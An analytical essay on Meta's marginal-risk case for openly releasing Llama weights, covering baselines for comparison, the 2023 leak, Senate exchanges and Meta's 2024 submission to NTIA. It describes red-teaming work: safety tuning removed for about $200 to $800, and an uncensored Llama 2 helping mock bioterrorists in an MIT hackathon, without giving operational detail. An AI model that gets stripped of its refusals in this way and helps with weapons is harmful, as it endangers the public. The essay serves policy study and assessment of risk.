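# Meta's marginal-risk argument for releasing Llama weights openly

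## What marginal risk means and which models Meta released

Meta released its first Llama language models in February 2023. A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue or answer the text a user gives it. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had made such models famous a few months earlier, kept its best models on its own servers and sold access to them. Starting with Llama 2, Meta instead let the public download its models and run them on their own machines.

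Critics worried that criminals, terrorists or hostile states could use the released models without anyone monitoring them. Meta answered that outside scrutiny would find flaws sooner, and that each release added little to what such groups could already do with a search engine, a rival's model or a model somebody else had put online. This second claim is the marginal-risk argument. Its strength depends on what the release is compared with, and Meta's comparison changed between 2023 and 2026.

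### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until its output fits the examples it has seen. Anyone with the weights, the code to run the model and enough computing power can use it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer can read the requests, block an account or replace the model at any time. The public can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually under a licence. Meta calls its releases "open source", but others dispute the label because Meta's licences have usually restricted use and the training data stay private. A developer can also share the weights with vetted researchers only, as Meta at first did with the original LLaMA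 model.

Unlike with most product decisions, a developer cannot take back published weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, examined this problem in a 2024 report. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a file, but people who already have it can still share it. The French company Mistral AI even published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. NTIA saw somewhat more room for legal takedowns with very large models, since running them usually takes a commercial data centre. That constraint has weakened. In October 2026 Meta advertised that its newest open model, with 816 billion parameters (another word for weights), fits on two Apple desktop computers (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

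The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, so it cannot moderate their requests or cut off a user who is planning a crime. Hospitals and banks count this privacy as an advantage, because they can run an open-weight model without sending confidential data to anyone.

Users can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Developers do this to adapt a model to a language or profession that its maker neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that the maker trained in, and whoever does this can then distribute the altered copy. Closed models have a similar problem, because users trade "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's refusals, and some companies sell fine-tuning through their APIs. NTIA still concluded that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards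 overall.

These facts make a company's estimate of danger before release more important for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A company that underestimates the danger of a closed model can withdraw it, but it cannot correct the same mistake with an open-weight model.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the risk in the world with the release minus the risk in the world without it. Risk here means expected harm: the number of attempts at some harmful act, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage a success does. The world without the release is the baseline. Nobody can observe it once the release has happened, so people who argue about marginal risk choose something that stands in for it. There are four main candidates:

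- Web search and textbooks, which is to say the world before language models.
- Existing closed models, including the cases in which users beat their safeguards.
- Existing open models, which have the same weaknesses as the new one but may be less capable.
- Whatever others would soon release anyway, which requires a forecast.

The published definitions of marginal risk do not all use the same baselines. A letter to NTIA that Stanford HAI (2024) published measured marginal risk against closed models and older technologies such as search engines. Several of its signatories had just set out a step-by-step method for assessing marginal risk. Meta's submission in the same round of comments used the same two baselines. NTIA then counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from comparable models with closed weights, the risk from other technology and smaller AI models, and the risk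 from weights already in circulation.

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people attempting some harmful task succeed 2% of the time with search alone, 5% with the best existing open model, and 6% with a closed model whose safeguards are sometimes bypassed. A company then publishes a new open model, with which they succeed 7% of the time. The new model's marginal risk is 5 percentage points compared with search, 2 points compared with the existing open model, and 1 point compared with the closed model.

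All three subtractions are correct, but they measure different things. The 5 points are what language models as a whole, including the new one, add to a library and an internet connection. The 1 point is closest to the definition, because search, the older open model and the closed model all exist already, and a determined attacker without the new model would use the best of them. NTIA's conditions give the same figure, because they require the risk to exceed that of every alternative, so only the smallest difference counts. The 2 points apply to an attacker who avoids the closed model, perhaps because it requires an account and its developer keeps records.

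Under the fourth baseline, the marginal risk depends on how soon another company would publish an equally capable model. If that were certain to happen four months later, the new release would add its 1 point for four months and nothing after that. Four months is a realistic assumption because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by that much on average since January 2026. But the next open model may take longer than average to arrive, or have stronger safeguards.

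Success rates also leave out the number of attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people a year would try the task with the closed model, and 150 would try if they could work unobserved on their own computers. The closed model would then produce 6 successes a year and the new open model 10.5. The difference is 4.5 successes, compared with 1 if each model were used for 100 attempts. Someone who believes that monitoring deters people will therefore estimate a larger marginal risk than someone who considers only the model's performance.

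Researchers can measure part of this directly in trials. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than a control group does without it. If the control group has only the internet, the trial estimates the first gap in the example, the 5 points. It doesn't measure what the new model adds to other models unless a further group works with one of those. It also doesn't measure how many people would try.

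Timing also makes marginal risk hard to assess. As NTIA pointed out, most research on what models can do uses models that are already public. This research can establish a baseline, but it provides little support for claims about the next release, and evidence that would justify withholding a model might appear only after its weights are out. A developer can test its own model before release, which gives it the best evidence but also means it is judging a decision in which it has a stake.

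### Low marginal risk and low risk

Marginal risk is a difference, so it can be small even when the absolute risk is large. In the example, the absolute risk with the new model is 7%, whichever baseline one prefers. That may be tolerable if success means a forged discount voucher, but if it means a released pathogen, 7% is alarming, and so was the earlier 6%. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the risks of open and closed models both need managing. A low marginal risk shows that blocking this one release would achieve little, but other measures may help, such as better safeguards on the closed model or defences that work whatever tool the attacker uses.

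A claim about one release is also narrower than a claim about a policy of releasing. Judging the policy requires comparing a future in which the company keeps publishing models with one in which it publishes none, and the second future would also lack any existing open models that came from the same company. The 5% baseline in the example might come from models the company itself released the year before, in which case the 2-point figure is right for the new release but too low for the policy. Critics later based their charge of circularity on this point. Meta's defenders can reply that other companies would have filled the gap, but that reply relies on the fourth baseline and its forecast.

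### The releases

The baselines available to Meta depended on how far a model was from the frontier, meaning the most capable models of its time. Meta could point to any stronger closed models that existed, and to any stronger open models, which, like Llama, lacked monitoring.

No single scale covers the whole period. For the early models, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) averages four tests popular at the time, covering school mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and sets the best result of the era to 100. On that scale, the largest Llama 2 model scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. In its submission to NTIA, Meta made an easier comparison, noting that Llama 2 beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on many tests. Both results can be true, but Meta's comparison makes Llama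 2 look closer to the frontier.

Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, came much closer. It scored 86 on the same scale, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. A 2024 report by Epoch AI, which TIME covered, found that Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after that version's release. In *LLaMa*, the researcher Andy Matuschak gives the same interval for open-weight models in general, which implies that Llama 3, released three months earlier, had not matched GPT-4.

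The most convenient measure of the later models is the index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Artificial Analysis gave Llama 4 Maverick, the stronger of the two Llama 4 models, 18 points in *Muse Spark* (2026) and 14 points four months later in *Muse Glimmer* (2026). The firm revises its index as tests go out of date, so a score is meaningful only when compared with others from the same date.

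The most recent release, Muse Spark Open, is an adapted version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had offered since August without its weights, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta gave the model extra safety training before publishing it. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that this training lowered its score by about one point on the index. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 listed the model's score beside those of Chinese open models in *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026).

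| Model | Date | Access | Rough distance from the frontier at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Researchers only; the weights leaked almost at once | No score on a common scale; GPT-4 came out in March 2023 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Download under Meta's licence, commercial use allowed | 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPT-4 was stronger still |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Download under a Llama licence | Short of the first GPT-4, then 13 months old |
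| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Download under a Llama licence | Level with the first GPT-4, 16 months on; 86, against 95.5 for GPT-4o |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Download under a Llama licence | Well behind; Cloutier and colleagues describe it as a setback for open models |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Fourth on the index with 52, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Download under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with almost no restrictions | 35, against 57 for Meta's own closed Muse Spark 1.2 |
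| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Download under the Muse Model License; large companies need a separate agreement | 39, against 46 and 45 for the open models MiMo-V2.6-Pro and GLM-5.3; further behind the closed leaders |

The distances are also rough because they depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public. On private tests, which developers cannot train for, the lag was 8 to 10 months. If the private tests are the better guide, closed models lead by more than the usual figures suggest, and it would take longer for someone else to publish equally capable weights.

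Stronger closed models were available for comparison at every one of Meta's open releases from Llama 2 on, but Meta's models were sometimes ahead of other open models. Cloutier and colleagues describe Llama 2 as the first open model to approach the frontier, and they credit Llama 3.1 405B with closing the open models' gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In those two cases, a comparison with existing open models would have shown a real increase in general ability. By October 2026, several Chinese open models scored higher than Muse Spark Open. General scores are only a proxy for danger, though. A model that ranks lower overall can still be better at one harmful task or easier to strip of its safeguards, and finding that out requires testing the task itself.

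## 2023: the LLaMA leak, Llama 2 and the comparison with web search

### The leak and the senators' letter

When Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers it approved. It said their work would help reduce bias, toxic output and misinformation. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Copies spread over BitTorrent, and Meta no longer controlled who had the model.

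On 6 June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They were the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They thought that Meta should have foreseen the leak and that it "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before sharing the model. They based this mostly on information they could not find. In LLaMA's release paper and model card (a short standard description of a model), they found measurements of bias but few details about testing for abuse. OpenAI had published far more about GPT-4, whose weights it had not released.

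The senators called LLaMA a significant increase in sophistication over the models that the public could already download. They also compared it with ChatGPT, which refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA complied. This test shows a difference in refusals but not necessarily in harm, since a swindler can write such a note unaided or ask ChatGPT for it without mentioning the pretence. There was also little evidence of actual misuse at that point. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot they had built on it, after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators acknowledged that criminals had already used the closed ChatGPT for malware and phishing, so some of the danger existed without LLaMA. They worried that Meta, unlike OpenAI, could no longer step in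 against such abuse.

The senators asked Meta whether it had assessed what would happen if the weights reached unauthorised people, and whether it had a rule for keeping models private based on their size or abilities. They also asked if it had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted environment on its own servers. That question changes the baseline for judging the release, because researchers could have used LLaMA under Meta's supervision without having the weights. The senators conceded that some research is harder that way.

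Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a company meeting he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research". Meta released its next model, Llama 2, to the public six weeks after the letter.

### How Meta justified Llama 2

Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 on 18 July, free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The company spoke of an open approach to "today's" AI technologies and repeated this qualifier in other statements that summer.

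Meta's researchers set out the fullest written case for open release in the technical paper *Llama 2* (2023). Their passage on release strategy is mostly about benefits. They argued that academics, civil society and industry could examine the risks together, that expertise would spread beyond the large technology companies, and that small businesses would get a model without the cost of training one. They conceded that some users would have bad intentions, and pointed to their progress in reducing toxic answers, but did not estimate what such users could do with Llama 2 that they could not do without it. The only alternative they mentioned was companies building AI "behind closed doors", which they compared with open release on access and innovation, without giving or implying a baseline for risk.

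Meta's researchers tested Llama 2 for dangerous abilities but reported the results in half a sentence. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to provoke harmful answers, an exercise called red teaming. Some of the tests concerned nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and there the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". "Marginal" more likely means "slight" here than "adding little risk beyond existing tools", because the researchers mentioned no control group, rival model or search engine with which they had compared Llama 2 on these tasks. They did not describe the tasks either, so outsiders could not judge how slight the findings were.

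Meta's safety tuning is also weak support for publishing weights. Meta tuned the chat version of Llama 2 to avoid topics such as bioterrorism and cybercrime, but it also released the pretrained version without this tuning. The researchers wrote that users of the pretrained version "need to be particularly cautious". On one test of toxic text, the largest pretrained model gave toxic answers 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for its chat version.

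The researchers did compare models on general safety. They put about 2,000 hostile prompts to several chat models and asked raters to identify the unsafe answers. Llama 2's chat versions did as well as or better than ChatGPT and three open models, Falcon, MPT and Vicuna (which university researchers had built on the first LLaMA). Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, made a much firmer claim. He told the BBC that he could assert "without any fear of contradiction" that Meta's models were safer than any other open-sourced models, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually 'quite stupid'*.

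Clegg gave the most explicit baseline in Meta's July case, existing open models. The researchers had been more careful, warning that the results depended on their choice of prompts and on the raters' subjective judgement. They also noted that Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, did particularly well on single questions, largely because its answers were short.

The comparison also holds only if users leave the safety tuning in place. Somebody published an "uncensored" version of the smallest Llama 2 model within two days of the release, according to *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), a study of how Llama 2 might help bioterrorists. Anyone planning harm would use versions without refusals, and the most capable of those would be the most useful. A model can therefore be the safest of its kind for ordinary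 customers and still add to what criminals can do.

Most of what Clegg said that month did not involve the comparison with web search. He told the BBC that warnings of existential danger were about superintelligent systems that did not exist, and that the models Meta was publishing fell far short of these and were "in many ways" quite stupid. In a Financial Times column, which Social Media Today quoted, he wrote that the public was "still in the foothills debating the perils we might find at the mountaintop". He added that advances in superintelligence might require a different response if they became more plausible.

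This is a claim that the absolute risk was low, and if it is right, no baseline is needed. But it responds to the fear of an AI that acts on its own, while the senators had asked about spam, fraud and malware. A program that cannot act on its own can still write thousands of convincing emails for a scammer. Elsewhere in the column, Clegg addressed weights directly, calling it a mistake to assume that releasing them makes a system more vulnerable, because outsiders find problems that a company's own teams take much longer to find. That argument concerns flaws in the model and does not cover users who have no interest in fixing them.

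Meta (2023) also released a statement of support with the model, in which about a hundred signatories welcomed the "visibility, scrutiny and trust" that openness would bring. The three-sentence statement did not compare Llama 2 with anything else. The signatories included professors at Berkeley, Harvard and several African and Indian universities, but investors and executives outnumbered them. Seven signatories worked for or advised the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and others came from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell the hardware needed to run such models. The statement is good evidence that many companies and academics wanted open models. Few signatories were known for work on security or weapons, and none gave a view on how much danger the release would add.

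### The exchange at the Senate forum

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues hosted more than twenty technology executives, researchers and advocates at an AI forum that was mostly closed to the press. In his prepared remarks, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) said that Meta were "not zealots" about openness and did not open-source everything. He considered openness the responsible approach "based on where the technology is now".

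Zuckerberg also told the senators that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi and that other countries were working on their own. He used this to argue that American companies should set the standard, but it also implies a baseline for judging marginal risk, in which developers would build on somebody else's weights if Meta did not release its own. He gave Meta's safeguards as a further reason, including the filters that cloud companies would add to the systems that "most people will actually use". A person could still avoid those filters by running the model at home.

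Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of social media and AI, said at the meeting that his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the altered model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet. Two people familiar with the meeting described the exchange anonymously to The Washington Post, whose report the Press Herald reprinted. Meta declined to comment.

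Two senators who were there gave reporters more details the following week. They said the weapon was anthrax and Zuckerberg's example of a public source was YouTube. Harris replied that such guides did not come up on YouTube, and that even if they did, they would not match the detail and guidance Llama 2 offered. One of the senators remembered this as one of the few moments that got the room's attention. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees Bursting Into Laughter*, which summarises a Politico article published months later, says instead that Zuckerberg found the same information with a Google search and the audience laughed at Harris. The reports from September 2023 are more reliable, and they mention neither a search nor laughter.

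In this reply Zuckerberg compared Llama 2 with the web, which Meta's researchers had not done in their paper. The comparison was ambitious for a developer, since search is the lowest of the baselines. To show that Llama 2 added nothing to search, Zuckerberg would have needed to compare how many people would find the information, recognise it as correct and manage to use it, with the model and without. Showing that the information is somewhere online is not enough.

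Harris's demonstration did not settle that either. Nobody outside the closed meeting could check whether the model's instructions were right, and language models of that period often gave wrong answers confidently. The demonstration's $800 cost is better evidence for a narrower point, that Meta's safeguards were cheap to remove.

That point creates a difficulty for Meta, because Zuckerberg had cited the safeguards as a reason the release was responsible. If the web already supplies everything Llama 2 without its refusals would tell a terrorist, the refusals protected nobody from terrorists, and if they do protect people, it matters that anyone can remove them for $800. Meta could reply that it trained the refusals mainly to protect ordinary users from toxic or misleading answers, which fits most of the safety testing in *Llama 2*. But the company's case on biological weapons would then depend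 entirely on the comparison with the web, and Meta had not published any test of that comparison.

### The MIT hackathon and its missing control group

In October, Gopal and colleagues, from MIT and the biosecurity organisations SecureBio and SecureDNA, published a more systematic version of Harris's demonstration. They asked 17 people in the Boston area, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play bioterrorists. The participants had one to three hours to find out whether they could obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The researchers chose that virus because it is notorious but would make a poor weapon today. Most people have some immunity from its modern descendants, and experts the researchers consulted estimated a roughly 95% chance that it would fail to spread.

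Each participant questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2 model and could also search the web. "Base" was Meta's chat model with its refusals intact, and "Spicy" was a variant that an independent developer had fine-tuned to answer without regard to ethics. The researchers had trained Spicy further on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference.

The researchers told participants to state their murderous intentions openly. No real terrorist would do this, but the researchers wanted to imitate a future model with nearly perfect safeguards. Llama 2's safeguards often failed when a user disguised the purpose of a question, but Base refused almost every openly malicious request, as a perfectly safeguarded model would. Spicy represented such a model after someone had fine-tuned it to remove the refusals.

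Eleven of the 17 participants closely followed the instructions. Spicy nearly always tried to help, sometimes after a remark about ethics, and all but one participant found it much more helpful than Base. The researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information a person would need. No participant obtained all of it, although one came very close, and several learned that the task would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. Participants lost considerable time to facts and citations that the models had made up. The researchers could extract everything on the checklist from Spicy in under an hour, but they had written the checklist and knew which answers to ignore.

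Gopal and colleagues also estimated that training a model of this size would cost an outsider $3 million to $6 million in rented computing, while the fine-tuning that produced the uncensored variant cost about $200. They concluded that publishing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the developer's safeguards were. In their view, the models of 2023 had arguably not yet reached the point where uncontrolled access does more harm than good.

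The hackathon supports one part of this well, since removing the refusals was cheap and the altered model complied. But it does not show that Llama 2 made anyone more dangerous than a search engine would have, because no group worked with the web alone. Every participant had both models and a browser, so nobody can say which of them produced the progress. Readers raised this online soon after publication, and some argued that without such a comparison the paper failed to make its central point. In *Propaganda or Science*, an online critic made a similar complaint after checking every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open models. Apart from statements by Anthropic that relied on unpublished data, the critic wrote, the evidence consisted of a single experiment without a control group.

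Gopal and colleagues had expected the objection and wrote that they did not claim models offer otherwise unattainable information. They argued that models affect what people attempt by saving them from searching through many pages, explaining difficult material to non-experts and helping them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. In the online discussion, one author agreed that the study did not really answer whether current open models were worse than internet search, and that a control study could be useful. The author added that they could perhaps have argued the same position without the hackathon, but that policy audiences often did not see how much a model can help a non-expert.

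The paper's reply is reasonable, but it makes a control group more necessary. The obvious way to test whether models make a hard task quicker and easier is to give a second group the same hours and only a browser. Later experiments included this comparison. Walsh (2024) describes one by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which every team had internet access and only some had a chatbot.

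The argument about future models is harder to dismiss. If a web-only group had done just as well as the others, this would have supported Zuckerberg's answer to Harris, but only for Llama 2. A later model might make fewer mistakes and explain more, and if anyone can remove its refusals for a few hundred dollars, the result for Llama 2 is weak evidence about its risk. Meta would have to repeat the comparison with the web for every release.

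### Openness or proliferation

Some of Meta's defenders doubted that withholding weights would achieve anything. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, argued that OpenAI had nothing to be secretive about because "half a dozen startups" had already developed the technology behind ChatGPT. According to Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, Meta released the Llama models on that premise. LeCun's baseline is what other companies have or soon will have. It weakens the idea that a developer can protect the world by keeping a method secret, but it does less to justify publishing weights, since a criminal can't download a startup's model just because the startup knows how to build one.

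LeCun and his Meta colleague Joelle Pineau also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023, along with more than 1,800 others. The signatories admitted that people can abuse open models but said the same is true of proprietary ones, which makes closed models the baseline for comparison. They did not discuss whether abuse is equally frequent or equally easy to stop with both, although the senators had based their complaint on that difference. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison" and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Many had no connection with Meta, and the signatories said they disagreed about how developers should release open models, so their signatures show support for openness in general more than for the release of any particular model.

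In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the programmer and teacher Jeremy Howard argued that if governments restrict open models, powerful groups will still train their own or obtain them through theft, bribery or blackmail. Only the very rich and the unscrupulous would then have the technology, and they might become more powerful than any state. This is a serious reply to people who assume that a ban would leave the world safe, but it conflicts with Clegg's view of the technology, since hoarding a program that is "quite stupid" would not give anyone power over states. Howard's reasoning applies to models much stronger than Llama 2, which are also the ones that worried Gopal and colleagues.

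Opponents described open release as proliferation, a word from nuclear weapons policy, because nobody can recall the weights. Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". OpenAI sold access to closed models and had a commercial interest in that view, as Meta did in the opposite one. Gopal and colleagues, who were less obvious opponents, described themselves as makers of open-source software who regretted their findings. They pointed out that societies do not share access to nuclear reactors even though outside tinkering might improve them.

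They proposed liability and compulsory insurance rather than a ban. Developers who published weights, or failed to guard them against theft, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set size, whoever caused it, and would have to insure against it. An insurer would then have to estimate the danger before release, and a model without relevant abilities would be cheap to insure. Under such a rule, Meta could not have defended itself by arguing that a stranger had removed the safeguards. One weakness is that a court or an insurer would still have to assess marginal risk by deciding whether a terrorist who used the model would have managed with a search engine.

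Both camps accepted that the models of 2023 were probably tolerable and that some later model might not be, but they set very different limits. Zuckerberg told the senators that Meta would reconsider if its systems came close to superintelligence. Gopal and colleagues put the limit at a reliable tutor that could guide a layperson through existing scientific knowledge, which would not need to surpass any human expert. Blumenthal and Hawley had asked in June whether Meta had guidelines for when to keep a model from the public. At the forum, Zuckerberg set a distant limit but gave no test for when a model was approaching it.

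## Early 2024: a method for marginal risk, and Meta's submission to the US government

Zuckerberg and Harris had argued about Llama 2 at the Senate forum without agreeing on what would settle the question. Five months later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 25 researchers, proposed six steps for judging whether open models add to a given kind of misuse. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other developers adapt, such as Llama 2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion. The steps are adapted from threat modelling, in which computer security specialists work out who might attack a system, and how.

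Most of the paper's co-authors worked at universities, but several came from organisations with an interest in openness, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and GitHub. One co-author, Joelle Pineau, was Meta's vice president for AI research.

The US government was studying the same question. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open models. The department's NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. Meta sent its comments in March and cited the researchers' month-old paper as the way to assess risk. NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in July.

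### The six steps, with phishing as the example

Phishing emails trick people into giving away a password or installing malicious software. In spear-phishing, the sender tailors the email to its recipient. An assessor who followed Kapoor and colleagues would take these steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. For spear-phishing, this might be a low-skilled swindler who plans the fraud and leaves the writing to a model. An intelligence service would be a separate case, because it already has people who write well.
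2. Describe the existing risk without open models, meaning how much phishing there already is and how much harm it does.
3. Describe the existing defences without open models. Email services and operating systems filter out many phishing messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those risks and defences. For phishing, the assessor would ask whether open models help swindlers to get past the filters, send more messages or deceive more readers.
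5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. Developers can train models to detect phishing, for example.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. An assessor might be assuming that writing emails used to be expensive, or that filters will keep working.

The assessor also has to choose a baseline in the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues allowed either the present state of the world or a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only through an API. They warned that anyone who uses the API baseline has to examine how well the API's safeguards work.

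An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a gang writes 1,000 tailored emails a week by hand. Filters let 10% through, and 5% of the people who receive one fall for it, so there are 5 victims. With an open model, the gang sends 10,000 emails. Filters still let 10% through, but the emails are slightly worse and only 4% of recipients fall for them, so there are 40 victims. The marginal risk compared with writing by hand is therefore 35 victims a week. If the gang had used a closed model whose developer blocked 30% of its requests, it would have sent 7,000 emails and found 28 victims, so the marginal risk of the open model compared with the closed one is 12 victims a week.

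Now suppose that email services improve their filters so that only 2% get through. The open model then leads to 8 victims a week instead of 40. The new filters also stop most handwritten emails, which now claim 1 victim a week instead of 5. In this example, better defences reduce the marginal risk compared with writing by hand from 35 victims a week to 7.

### How earlier studies of misuse scored

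Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which of the steps each study completed. They found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven.

For phishing, Kapoor and colleagues examined Hazell's *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2023). They found that it identified the threat clearly and partly described the existing risk and possible new defences. But it barely examined how well current protections work, and it did not show how open models would get past them or state its assumptions. They rated Gopal and colleagues' hackathon lower. It identified the threat clearly and partly covered existing defences, but it did not adequately address the other four steps, which include comparing open models with the internet and with closed models whose safeguards users had bypassed. Musser's study of disinformation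 had shown that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but Kapoor and colleagues objected that propagandists probably spend much more on distribution, for instance on maintaining fake accounts that escape moderation.

The one complete analysis, a study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues, did show a marginal risk. As a baseline, they found that less than 1% of such material on the forums they studied was photorealistic and computer-generated. They then showed that most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public, and explained how a surge of it would burden moderators and police.

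Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps in two areas. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let non-experts produce such images of a specific person, while closed models can refuse. They judged it low for finding security flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and the researchers knew of no case of criminals successfully using open models. They also gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same faulty code, and both found the error. One piece of code is weak evidence, but it illustrates the comparison with a closed model that most earlier studies had left out.

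The method therefore doesn't always favour openness, and it works better for harms that leave a record. Researchers can count abusive images and fraudulent emails, but they have no record of pandemics that terrorists started with a chatbot's help, so a study of bioterrorism can hardly complete the fourth step in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but that it did not demonstrate a greater risk on its own. Such a study doesn't show that the risk is small either. Overall, they found that research could not yet characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse.

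They also noted that their steps give no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or against the downsides of not releasing, and that the steps cover only dangers somebody has already thought of.

The idea of marginal risk spread faster than measurements of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was a broad consensus by January 2025 that the risks of openness should be judged this way. But in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), three of whom had helped write the six steps, still listed 16 unsolved problems, including some in evaluation. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

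### Meta's argument, step by step

Meta devoted most of its 48-page submission to the benefits of openness, American competitiveness and technical standards. It called for a "marginal risk analysis" and named two baselines, preexisting technologies and closed models. Its argument, most of which fits on a few pages, has five parts:

- Phishing is much older than language models, and it does harm only when somebody acts on the email, so the models do not necessarily increase the risk.
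- The weights of a closed model can become public through theft, a leak or an accident.
- The safeguards on closed models fail.
- Weights similar to those of today's closed models will become widely available in any case.
- It therefore does not follow that closed models are inherently safer.

Meta was right that phishing is old and that the best defences work at the receiving end. If an account requires a second proof of identity, a stolen password is less useful, whoever wrote the email. But where harm occurs is a separate question from how much occurs. Meta accepted that language models could produce sophisticated phishing emails "at scale", and more emails mean more victims if nothing else changes. To show that the marginal risk was zero, Meta would have had to show that defences improve enough to cancel the increase. It cited research by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues which found that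 language models are good at detecting phishing. This is evidence that defenders gain something, but not that they gain as much as attackers.

NTIA later took nearly the opposite view, judging that help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term advantage that open weights give cyber attackers. Phishing was also an easy example for Meta, since it is common and companies have long experience fighting it. Meta did not work through any other misuse in this way, including biological weapons, which Harris had raised.

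Closed weights can leak, and Meta cited recent leaks and the arrest in March 2024 of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. But a thief who sells secrets to one buyer does less to spread them than a company that offers weights to everyone. If a closed model has a 10% chance of leaking while it is still useful to criminals, keeping it closed avoids roughly 90% of the extra danger of publishing it. Meta gave no estimate of this chance. It did promise to limit staff access to its own unreleased frontier weights until it had assessed them, and to watch for insider threats, which would make little sense if such protection usually failed.

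Safeguards on closed models sometimes fail, and Kapoor and colleagues also insisted on counting those failures. But an imperfect safeguard can still stop some attackers, and the developer can repair it. Meta conceded that the provider of an open model "can't issue patches". It also knew of no way to regain control of published weights by technical means that determined and capable people could not overcome. But it argued that criminals who find a weakness in a closed model are unlikely to report it, so the developer has to discover it alone.

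OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-linked groups that were using ChatGPT for cyber operations, and it credited this to its control over access. NTIA pointed out that these groups had used a closed model although open ones were available. The case is therefore evidence both that monitoring works and that closed models attract serious attackers.

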